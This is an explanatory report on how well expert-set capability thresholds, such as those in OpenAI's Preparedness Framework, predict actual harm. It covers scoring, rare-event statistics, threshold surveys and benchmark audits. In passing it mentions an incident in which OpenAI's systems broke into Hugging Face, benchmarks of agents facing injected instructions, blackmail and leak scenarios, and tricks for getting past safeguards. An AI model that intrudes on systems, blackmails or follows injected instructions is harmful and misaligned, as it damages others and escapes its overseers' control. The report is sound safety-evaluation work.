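# How well expert-set criteria for dangerous AI capabilities predict real-world harm

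## What it means for a danger criterion to predict harm

Companies that build large AI models test them, usually before release, for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or growing a dangerous virus. Governments and independent evaluators run similar tests. Such a test is called a *capability evaluation*, and it measures what a model can do, or can help a person do, in a domain where misuse would be harmful. Someone has to decide how high a score is alarming, and because there is little data on harms traceable to AI, a group of experts generally makes that decision using their own judgement.

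The *indicator* is the quantity the test measures, such as the share of virology questions a model answers correctly, or the share of untrained volunteers who complete a laboratory procedure with its help. The *threshold* is the value of the indicator, or sometimes just a description of an ability, at which a developer or government says extra safeguards are needed. An indicator and its threshold together make a *criterion* for judging a model dangerous.

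A criterion can fail because of its indicator or its threshold. If the indicator tracks the wrong thing, no threshold will make the criterion predict harm well. Even with a good indicator, setting the threshold means trading missed dangers against false alarms. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) gives rough numbers for this trade-off, using hypothetical curves for *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. On these curves, a superforecaster who catches 84% of real threats raises false alarms in 50% of harmless cases, while one who catches half of the threats raises them in 16%. For an ordinary forecaster with the same detection rates, the false alarm rates are 67% and 31%. Skill reduces false alarms at each detection rate, but choosing how many to accept is a value judgement, which Tetlock and colleagues would leave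 to policymakers. Experts who set a threshold are therefore making that judgement as well as a forecast.

A danger criterion needs *predictive validity*, the degree to which a measurement taken now forecasts the later outcome it stands for. A hiring test has it when high scorers go on to do the job well. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies the idea from psychological testing to AI, describing it as whether a score predicts performance in real-world deployment. Researchers know little about the predictive validity of AI tests, even where nothing dangerous is at stake. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of common-sense benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for scoring AI models), calls the relationship between scores and usefulness outside the test relatively unmapped. A danger criterion has to predict damage to people or property, which is several steps further removed from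 the test than usefulness is.

### The chain from a score to damage

Older hazardous industries set limits on the risk of harm itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one per billion flight-hours. AI developers mostly set thresholds for capability instead, as a proxy for risk. This works only if capability leads to harm at a roughly known rate.

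Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, spell out what lies in between. They build the risk of deliberate misuse from four factors:

*expected damage per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success*

A test score matters only indirectly, through its effect on the four factors, and that effect can fail at several points.

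A test score may misstate a model's ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which examined 56 benchmarks, found that safety benchmarks assigned to the same concept often agreed only weakly in how they ranked models, so a high rank on one may mean little. Testers may also get less out of a model than later users will, because they give it fewer attempts or weaker software tools, a problem that Ziosi and colleagues describe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current tests cannot, in general, rule out a given harmful capability.

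Even if a model really has a dangerous ability, that ability matters for misuse only if it adds to what people could already do with a search engine and a textbook. This addition is called *uplift*. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) expresses it as a ratio, *U*, of how well people perform with the model to how well they perform without it. If 10% of volunteers finish a task unaided and 30% finish it with the model, *U* is 3. If nobody can finish it unaided and some can with the model, *U* is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a warning sign in itself. A model can score very well on a written exam and still leave *U* close to 1, for instance when the hard part of the task is manual skill rather than knowledge.

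Asking volunteers to make a weapon would be unethical, so trials that measure uplift use a safe stand-in task. Success at the stand-in may not carry over to the real task. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to show that a stand-in predicts performance on similar tasks before extending its results to the dangerous one. As an example, they suggest that it should explain more than a quarter of the variance.

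Harm also requires someone to attempt it. Murray and colleagues count actors and attempts separately because AI could draw in less skilled people and could also let each attacker strike more often. A capability score measures neither. For a model that acts harmfully by itself, the corresponding quantity is its propensity, meaning how readily it uses an ability it has. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends assessing propensity alongside capability.

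An attempt also has to get through every stage. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) models a scenario in which criminals attack large corporations. The model starts with the number of actors and the number of attempts, followed by three probabilities and then the damage in dollars. The study links its benchmark to only one of the three probabilities, which depends on creating malware.

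A model with a given test score can lead to very different amounts of harm, depending on how criminals and defenders respond to it. In an invented example, criminal groups make ten attempts a year, and each attempt must clear three stages, with chances of 50%, 10% and 20%. One attempt in a hundred succeeds, or about one a decade. If each success causes $50 million in damage, expected damage is $5 million a year. A new model then triples the chance at the middle stage to 30%, which raises expected damage to $15 million a year if nothing else changes. If defenders use the same model to cut the chance at the last stage from 20% to just under 7%, expected damage falls back to about $5 million. If defenders do nothing and the model also leads criminals to make twice as many attempts, it rises to $30 million.

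### Three questions that are easy to run together

"A model that passes this test will be dangerous" bundles several predictions, and it pays to take them apart.

There are three questions to ask about a danger criterion. The first is whether experts foresaw when a model would meet it. Running the test on each new model answers this. The second is whether, once a model meets the criterion, people, or models acting on their own, can do things they could not do before. An experiment can answer this, at some expense. The third is whether harm follows, in the form of more epidemics, break-ins or deaths than there would otherwise have been.

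Experts' accuracy in forecasting when models will reach a score is little evidence of whether the score predicts harm or whether the threshold is in the right place. Experts might expect a score to take ten years, see models reach it in one, and still be right about what it means for a novice in a laboratory. They might also predict the right year for a test that has no bearing on what anyone can do. A forecast that is too late counts against experts' grasp of AI progress, but judging where they put the threshold requires separate evidence.

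Whether a criterion predicts harm is easier to check for some kinds of harm than for others. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly estimates of actual harm don't change, people can review the model. This test is workable for frequent harms such as cybercrime, at least where someone keeps the figures, but not for the catastrophes that worry experts most.

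### Scoring a probability

Experts mostly give their forecasts as probabilities, and a single outcome can almost never show whether a probability was right. If an expert gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, the forecast may still have been sound. Checking experts' accuracy therefore requires a set of forecasts, each with a *resolution*, which is a known outcome that settles the question under wording fixed in advance.

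*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a calibrated expert gives each of many events a 20% chance, about one in five of them happens. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, made this comparison for 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. When the forecaster gave an 80% or higher chance of rain, it rained about half the time.

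Calibration can't be the whole of it, since a forecaster who repeats the long-run average every day will be well calibrated and of no use to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The measure that Brier proposed also gives credit for telling one occasion from another. In its common modern form, for yes-or-no events, the *Brier score* is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

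*B = [(f₁ − o₁)² + … + (fₙ − oₙ)²] / n*

Here *f* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Say an expert gives three events 80%, 30% and 10%, and only the first happens. The gaps are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, their squares 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, and the average is about 0.047. Zero is perfect and 1 is as bad as possible, while answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. (Brier's original version counts the error on "rain" and the error on "no rain" and so runs from 0 to 2. On that scale his example forecaster scored 0.19 over ten occasions, against 0.42 for someone who knew that it would rain on three of them and said 30% every time.)

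An average Brier score can hide how well someone forecasts rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) illustrates this with 50 questions that are coin-flips and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin-flips scores about 0.125. One who has no insight into the rare events but is moderately good on the coin-flips scores about 0.1, which is better because lower scores are better. Someone who used the overall score to decide whom to trust about catastrophes would therefore choose the wrong forecaster.

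### Why waiting for the harm rarely settles it

Catastrophes are often much rarer than 5%. Suppose a disaster has a 0.3% chance of happening each year, and this is expected to rise to 1.5% once models meet a criterion. Experts gave figures like these in connection with a virology test. After models met the criterion, we would have to wait to find out whether the higher figure was right.

If it was, a year passes without the event with probability 0.985. If the risk never moved from 0.3%, the probability is 0.997. Each quiet year therefore multiplies the odds on the higher figure by 0.985/0.997, or about 0.988. That is a shift of little more than 1%. Ten quiet years bring the multiplier to 0.89, which should hardly change anyone's mind. For evidence of ten to one in favour of the lower figure, the number of quiet years has to be

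*n = ln 10 / ln(0.997/0.985) ≈ 190*

An actual disaster would be stronger evidence than a quiet year, but still limited. It is five times as likely at an annual risk of 1.5% as at 0.3%, and about 133 quiet years would cancel out that evidence. These calculations also assume that the risk stays constant for two centuries, which is implausible. Scoring the forecasts doesn't help either, because even if 1.5% is exactly right, the expert who gives that figure can expect to beat the one who says 0.3% by only about 0.00014 on the Brier score.

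Seismologists also forecast very rare events, but they can pool many forecasts. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends checking, before seeing any observations, whether the expected amount of data could distinguish two forecasts. One of its simulations, with events of probability one in a thousand, uses between 2,000 and 20,000 separate bins. Forecasters of global catastrophe have only one world to observe, one year at a time.

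A good forecasting record on other kinds of questions cannot fill the gap either. The tournaments where superforecasters made their reputations deliberately used questions to which experts assigned probabilities between 10% and 90%. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that nobody had tested whether the same ways of selecting and training forecasters work for tail risks, and they saw sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit to fall towards zero as events get rarer. They also relay their critics' complaint that it may take centuries to discover who is well calibrated about such risks, and the arithmetic above gives it some support.

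Danger criteria are hard to test because harm is rare and because a warning can prevent the event it predicts. Such *self-defeating forecasts* are well studied in medicine. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes software that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure among patients with sepsis. Doctors see the alert and give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the blood pressure holds. An auditor who compares predictions with outcomes then concludes that the software exaggerates the risk, and better treatment makes the software look less accurate. An AI developer that judges a model dangerous, adds safeguards and then sees no attack has the same problem, because its record would look the same if the criterion had been a false alarm.

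Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomised trials in which some hospitals use the software and others don't. A similar trial isn't possible for warnings about AI, because nobody can make half the world ignore them. Anyone who claims that a warning prevented harm therefore needs indirect evidence, such as blocked attempts or tests of the model with its safeguards off. Without such evidence, people could use the same claim to excuse any failed forecast of disaster.

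Misuse may also go uncounted. Ziosi and colleagues note that public collections of AI incidents, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD AI Incidents Monitor, depend on voluntary reports. Criminals have no reason to say which tools they used. Undercounting makes a sound criterion look like a false alarm. Incidents can also make a criterion look more predictive than it is, because an attacker who used a model might have succeeded without it, in which case the model provided no uplift.

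Finally, Vaccaro and colleagues observe that trials with human participants can take months to plan, run and analyse, while new models arrive far faster. By the time an outcome is known, people are using a different model from the one that met the criterion. They propose a statistical formula, fitted to older models, that estimates uplift from benchmark scores. This would save time, but it assumes that the relationship between scores and uplift holds from one generation of models to the next, which is close to what is in doubt.

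### Testing the earlier links

Most of the test therefore has to rely on intermediate outcomes, such as whether novices with a model get further in a laboratory than novices without one, or whether a model can complete a simulated break-in. These results arrive within months, and many of the questions have probabilities between 10% and 90%, the range where forecasting skill is measurable. Tetlock and colleagues similarly defend short-range forecasts as potential early-warning indicators of larger disasters. But intermediate outcomes are proxies, and good proxies are hard to choose. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call existential risk a domain with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies".

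We can learn more about whether a criterion predicts harm from a failure at one link in the chain than from a success. If a large, well-run trial finds that a model adds nothing to what novices achieve in the laboratory, a criterion that depends on the model helping novices has failed at that link, and nobody has to wait 190 years to see whether an epidemic occurs. If the trial finds a large effect, the criterion has passed at that link, but we still have to judge how many people would try and how often they would succeed outside the laboratory.

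## How developers and governments choose their criteria and whether they check them

To set a danger criterion, a developer starts with a harm that has not yet happened and works back to something it can test. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all used capability thresholds in 2025 to help decide whether to pause development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the steps from harm to test in enough detail to follow.

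### From a feared harm to a test score

OpenAI restricts its Preparedness Framework to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks a capability only if the capability could plausibly lead to such harm and there is a test whose results correspond closely to the potential for that harm. The harm must also be new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy once it begins. The three capabilities that qualify are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

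"New" here means that nobody could have produced the outcome, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021. This keeps the framework focused on what AI adds, but it also leaves OpenAI with no past cases to use in setting thresholds for the harms it tracks. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that it may need significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized".

For each capability, OpenAI writes a threat model, an account of who might do what with it, and then describes an ability that would meaningfully raise the risk. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI will not release it without sufficient safeguards. A model at the Critical level opens an unprecedented route to severe harm and needs safeguards even during development.

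| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to "create known biological or chemical threats" | The model enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or, connected to equipment, completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat "without human intervention" |
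| Cybersecurity | The model removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance because it can run a whole attack on "reasonably hardened targets" automatically, or can find flaws that are useful in real attacks and exploit them automatically | The model finds and develops "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from "a high level desired goal" alone |

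(A zero-day exploit is a way of attacking a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.)

Because the thresholds use words such as "meaningful", "reasonably" and "many", two experts could look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model meets a threshold. "Novice" is also ambiguous, since OpenAI uses it for anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which could describe a biology student or a laboratory technician. Among the High and Critical thresholds, only the Critical one for self-improvement includes a rate, which is progress equal to a generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

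To turn a description of a dangerous capability into a test, someone has to decide what currently stops people from causing the harm. For OpenAI's High biological threshold, the threat is more frequent terrorist attacks using known agents, and the supposed obstacle is that people with a little training lack expert knowledge and help in the laboratory. OpenAI therefore tests whether a model can supply that knowledge and help at five stages, which it calls ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Domain experts develop the tests, which cover topics such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

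Every covered model goes through a set of automated tests before release. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the level in question. The framework gives neither the scores nor the reasoning behind them.

Each of these steps involves a forecast. Choosing a threat model means predicting who would attack, and choosing a bottleneck means predicting that these attackers fail today because they lack expert help. Relying on the test assumes that a model that answers the questions would remove that obstacle, and setting a cut-off assumes that a particular number of right answers is enough. OpenAI makes one more assumption for chemical weapons by using biological tests as the indicator for the combined biological and chemical category. It does so because biological weapons could do more damage, but a model unusually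 strong in chemistry might not stand out.

A trial that compares volunteers using a new model with volunteers using today's internet doesn't test the model against the 2021 baseline, because today's internet includes other AI models. A model could easily exceed the 2021 baseline yet add nothing to what a rival's product already offers. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

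### Who makes the decision

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, whose members are appointed by the company's leadership for one-year terms, approves the threat models and reviews the test results. The scores inform the group's finding but do not determine it, and OpenAI describes the basis as "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If the group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study, outside testing or a consultation with experts. The group then makes a recommendation to the chief executive or their delegate, who makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board can reverse that decision.

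OpenAI says that it draws on academic researchers, independent domain experts, industry bodies and the US government "where appropriate". In its framework, OpenAI does not name the experts, say how many took part, or explain what it asked them or how it combined their answers. The advisory group may seek an independent opinion on the evidence but doesn't have to. The experts may well have given good advice, but the framework records no individual judgements that anyone could later score.

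### Deciding that danger "cannot be ruled out"

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), citing internal evaluations from the preceding few days and expert assessments. The announcement gives no test scores or probability and does not identify the experts.

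Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the advisory group can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for further research. The framework does not include the phrase "cannot rule out", but OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards before a formal finding if a model looks likely to cross a threshold. If a model reaches the Critical level, the framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, with no finding yet that Astra had reached that level, OpenAI paused only the internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

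There is a good case for acting on a mere possibility. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, *C* the cost of safeguards, and *L* the expected loss they would prevent if it has. Safeguards are worth their cost when

*p > C / L*

If a harm would be fifty times as large as the burden of guarding against it, a developer should take precautions whenever the probability of harm exceeds 2%. If it raises ten alarms, each at a probability of 10%, it should expect about nine to be false, even though it was right to raise all ten. A record of mostly false alarms would therefore be weak evidence of bad judgement. The burden isn't trivial, however. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

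Because testing has limits, as the Singapore Consensus acknowledges, "cannot rule out" would apply to almost any capable model if taken literally. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, yet it placed an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High rather than Critical. The difference between the two decisions therefore depends on a judgement about how strong the results must be before the doubt counts, and neither the framework nor the August announcement gives a rule for making it.

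By 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. This supports the August decision as a forecast of OpenAI's later test results. But it is only one case, OpenAI both made the forecast and judged whether it was correct, and the result concerns what the model can do rather than any harm that followed. If developers published their "cannot rule out" decisions alongside the later findings, outsiders could at least calculate how often the suspicion proved correct.

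### What experts want thresholds to rest on

Surveys can show whether experts outside the companies approve of this way of setting thresholds. Schuett and colleagues invited 379 experts to complete such a survey between mid-September and mid-October 2024, and 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to an expert network run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and the rest were AI researchers at leading institutions.

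Survey respondents rated 98 statements, grouped under 13 questions, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The questions covered what qualities thresholds should have, how to define and justify them, what role each type should play, and how many there should be. They also covered who should set thresholds, who should contribute, when to test models against them, who should verify the results, and what the difficulties are. The rest covered what should happen when a model exceeds a threshold, what safeguards are adequate, and how thresholds should change as AI improves.

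| Statement, shortened | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| External actors should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay within risk thresholds | 1.44 |
| Limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.21 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
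| Threat models should inform capability thresholds | 1.05 |
| Studies of human uplift should inform capability thresholds | 0.61 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The last statement drew the strongest disagreement in the survey. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI writes the threshold, runs the test and judges the result, and it decides whether to seek outside advice. Respondents preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people, and they wanted accredited third parties to verify whether a model exceeds a threshold (1.28).

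Respondents supported basing capability thresholds on threat models, which are arguments about how harm might come about, more strongly than on uplift studies, which are experiments. Both scores were positive, and the survey doesn't show why they differed. Perhaps respondents thought a threat model has to come first, since it determines which uplift to measure. But they also agreed that experts lack common threat models for many risks (1.06). Schuett and colleagues add that much work on threat models is not public, and that there is often no clear reasoning for why a model above a given capability threshold would pose significant risk.

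Respondents showed little enthusiasm for basing decisions on numerical thresholds. When asked whether thresholds should be quantitative or at least semi-quantitative, 32.2% neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest neutral share for any statement. When asked whether exceeding a risk threshold, defined by the probability and severity of harm, should trigger a strict rule against release, they gave an average response of 0.00, mainly because they distrusted current methods of estimating risk. One participant in a parallel public consultation wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

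Governments have nevertheless set precise thresholds for the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. A US executive order, since rescinded, set requirements for models above 10²⁶. Computation is easy to measure and verify, but it is a less direct measure of harm than a capability test, because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Respondents agreed that computation alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk (1.20). They were more favourable to using it to select models for closer examination (0.68), though people in the private sector tended to disagree and everyone else tended to agree.

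Another approach is the "red line", an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Western and Chinese scientists proposed several at a meeting in Beijing in 2024. Their cyber red line is that no AI system should be able to carry out autonomous attacks causing serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Unlike OpenAI's cyber thresholds, this red line specifies the damage, so a large enough real attack would show that a model had crossed it, but too late for the company to prevent the harm.

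The survey has several weaknesses as a guide to expert opinion. All the questions were optional, and only about 113 people answered the last ones. The sectors were unevenly represented, and respondents may have understood terms differently. For example, the survey's definition of "capability threshold" included the safeguards that go with a capability, which many people would treat separately. Schuett and colleagues also point out that respondents were never asked directly whether thresholds are a suitable tool, so the survey may have implied that they are.

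The survey measured what experts think thresholds should be like. It did not ask them to forecast anything, so their agreement can't be checked against later events. None of the 13 questions covered whether anyone should compare old thresholds with later harm. Respondents did want thresholds to be "future-proof" (1.47), meaning frequently updated, but this doesn't show what evidence they think the updates should be based on.

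### Looking back at earlier decisions

Ziosi and colleagues note that most risk management standards include a monitoring and review stage, but their own review of open problems in managing AI risk omits it to keep the scope manageable.

OpenAI's framework doesn't require the company to return to a threshold decision after a year or two and compare it with what happened, though it includes some of what such a review would need. OpenAI documents the advisory group's decisions and reasoning internally, publishes test results for major releases, and reviews the framework at least once a year "for continued sufficiency". It also reviews a safeguard if it finds reasonable evidence that the safeguard isn't working as expected, and it calls past deployments an important source of information about existing risks.

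When OpenAI writes about validating its tests, it means only checking whether they correctly identify models that have reached a threshold. It wants tests with high precision and recall, so that they raise few false alarms and miss few such models, and it uses deep dives to confirm what the automated tests found. A test could meet this standard perfectly and still fail to predict harm if the threshold describes an ability that attackers don't need.

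Evidence about harm would have to come largely from incident reports. Schuett and colleagues found moderate support for requiring companies to disclose publicly that a model has exceeded a threshold (0.81), and many participants in the public consultation wanted mandatory reporting. But disclosing that a model has exceeded a threshold only reveals a test result. To check whether the threshold predicts harm, investigators need reports of attacks that identify the model involved, its rating at the time, and what the attacker could have done without it.

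OpenAI investigates misuse of its products, including covert influence campaigns, but its 2025 Preparedness Framework mentions those investigations when explaining how the company will handle persuasion, a risk the framework no longer tracks. New laws have not moved OpenAI's thresholds out of the Preparedness Framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for how the company defines and manages the most serious risks.

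### Why thresholds change

OpenAI released a beta version of its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and called it a "living document" (OpenAI, 2023). The April 2025 revision came with a change log, which shows the kind of evidence behind the changes. OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels because they played no part in its operations. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research, arguing that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. It split "model autonomy" into several parts and kept only self-improvement among the tracked categories, because the threat models for the others were not mature enough.

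OpenAI also abandoned as flawed its method of testing safeguards by rerunning capability tests on models with the safeguards in place. It now assesses each safeguard more thoroughly. This is a real correction, but only to how the company tests safeguards. For its changes more generally, OpenAI cites a year of experience with safety frameworks, more frequent releases and more capable models. In the log, it does not attribute any change to a harm that occurred, a predicted harm that did not occur, or a test that had become too easy.

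Dropping the lower levels makes the criteria harder to check. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary on the revision, accepts that one could call Low and Medium non-functional but defends them as part of a scale that helped people think about how dangerous different models are. The lower levels could also have provided early tests of the framework. If a developer stated what it expected to see from Medium models and then saw something else, it would learn about its scale before a High model arrived. With only High and Critical left, the first such test comes when the potential harm is already serious.

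In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. When it announced its suspicions about Astra on 7 August 2026, it was still using the 2025 definition of Critical. Eleven days later, Constantin reported that the company was rewriting the framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI said its work on safeguards had become more urgent because of the preliminary evidence about Astra and an incident in which OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

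The incident is the closest thing to a real-world outcome behind any of these changes. OpenAI says that Astra, the first model it rated Critical, was not involved, so the systems that broke in must have had a lower rating. An intrusion at one company falls far short of what OpenAI calls severe harm, so the incident doesn't mean the Critical threshold is too high. To review the framework properly, reviewers would need to check whether anyone using it beforehand would have expected this kind of intrusion from a model below Critical. They would also have to use the old wording, because a rewritten criterion cannot show whether the earlier one predicted well.

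### Checking tests against other tests

Researchers have begun to audit safety tests systematically, but by comparing them with other tests. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026), Wang, Han and colleagues examined four benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. They ran the benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 to find out whether a developer choosing between models could substitute a score on one benchmark for a score on another.

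One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether recorded agent behaviour is safe or unsafe. Its main score, *F₁*, combines precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe cases that the model catches. If a share *π* of the cases is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of *π*, and its score is

*F₁ = 2π / (1 + π)*

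In R-Judge, 52.7% of cases are unsafe, so a model that labels every case unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, even though they could tell some safe cases from unsafe ones. A developer who set a cut-off at 0.65 would pass a model that gave every case the same label.

Three of the benchmarks had results for the same 18 models, and they ranked those models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, ranked safest on AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks. But it had the second-worst result on InjecAgent, which tests resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, and it was the worst at recognising safe behaviour in R-Judge. This may be partly because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is unable to do the tasks. Wang and colleagues stress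 that the benchmarks measure different behaviours and that disagreement does not make any of them invalid. Still, the choice of indicator can change which model looks dangerous, even before anyone discusses a threshold.

The audit also shows how easily a small sample can mislead. Among seven models, those that were better at recognising safe behaviour in R-Judge seemed to do worse on AgentHarm, with a rank correlation of −0.64. (A rank correlation runs from −1, for opposite orderings, to 1, for identical ones.) Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets showed a correlation of at least 0.5, either positive or negative. Few developers release enough models for anyone to estimate such correlations reliably from one company's results.

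Wang and colleagues then compared the scores with general knowledge, measured by two standard exams, and with three behaviours outside the benchmarks: success at simulated customer-service tasks, avoidance of blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and refusal of forbidden requests that use known tricks to get past safeguards. General knowledge correlated with task success at 0.60. After allowing for general knowledge, they found no clear link between any of the safety scores and task success, although their sample was too small to rule out a meaningful one. The strongest link, 0.72, was between AgentHarm and refusal of the requests that used tricks. Since both measure willingness to comply with harmful requests, this is mainly evidence that two tests of the same thing agree.

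The audit shows whether one test can replace another and how far a score reflects general knowledge. It uses no data on actual harm, so it cannot show whether low-scoring models go on to cause more damage. Wang and colleagues state that none of their outside measures "estimates deployment harm".

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assessed chemical and biological risks in 12 commercial models by measuring each model's knowledge, its resistance to repeated attempts to get past its safeguards, and the usability of its answers when it complies. They state that their concept of dangerous capability does not cover realised harm, which also depends on users' intentions and the circumstances of deployment. Three experts who graded a sample agreed closely with one another, at 0.91 for resistance and 0.85 for harmfulness on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Their grades are therefore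 consistent, but all three could share the same mistaken idea of what would help an attacker.

An AI model does most of the grading in *FUSE*. It ranked responses in roughly the same order as the experts but scored harmfulness 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale. Jin and colleagues therefore use it to rank models and not to measure absolute risk. A threshold needs an absolute measure. For example, if experts set a cut-off at 60 on their own scale, an answer they would grade at 45 would get about 63 from the AI grader and count as dangerous.

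## Methods for eliciting expert judgement and their record

OpenAI's framework does not describe how the company questions its experts or combines their answers, though both choices affect the accuracy of the result. Researchers have compared ways of collecting expert judgement since the 1950s, mostly in fields where somebody could later check the answers, such as ecology, engineering and world politics. The main methods are the one-off survey, the Delphi method, the IDEA protocol, Cooke's Classical Model and the forecasting tournament. They differ mainly in whether experts learn what the others think and whether the answers of experts with better records get more weight.

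### Asking once and averaging

In a one-off survey, researchers send a group of experts the same questions, collect their answers privately and report the mean or median. The 2024 survey on AI thresholds by Schuett and colleagues used this method. When the answers are forecasts, the average serves as the group's prediction.

Averaging works because individual mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose every expert's error has variance *σ²*, and the errors of any two experts have correlation *ρ*. The error of the average of *n* experts then has variance

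*σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]*

Averaging ten experts' estimates cuts the error variance to a tenth of a single expert's if their errors are unrelated. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, ten experts cut the variance only to 55%, and a thousand cut it to just over 50%. People who read the same papers and talk to each other tend to make the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, recommend a panel of five to 20 experts with different kinds of knowledge.

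Surveys are also sensitive to wording, since respondents usually cannot ask what a question means. Rowe and Wright cite an American survey from 1940 in which 96% of people said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22% believed in it to the extent of letting radicals hold meetings and express their views to the community.

According to Rowe and Wright, people judge frequencies better than the chance of a single event. In one study they cite, 80% of entrepreneurs put their own chance of success at 70% or better, although the survival rate for new businesses was as low as 33%. Rowe and Wright suggest asking instead how many businesses of this kind survive. This advice is hard to follow for an AI catastrophe, which has no obvious class of past cases to count.

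### The Delphi method

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, designed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get the benefits of group discussion without the social pressure. A facilitator runs it using questionnaires.

1. In the classical version, the experts begin by listing the issues they think are important, and the facilitator turns these into questions with numerical answers. Most later studies skip this step.
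2. Each expert answers privately.
3. The facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers without names, usually the median and quartiles. Experts whose answers fall outside the middle half may have to give their reasons, also anonymously.
4. The experts answer again. The facilitator repeats the cycle until the answers settle, generally after two or three rounds.
5. The facilitator takes the mean or median of the final answers, counting every expert equally.

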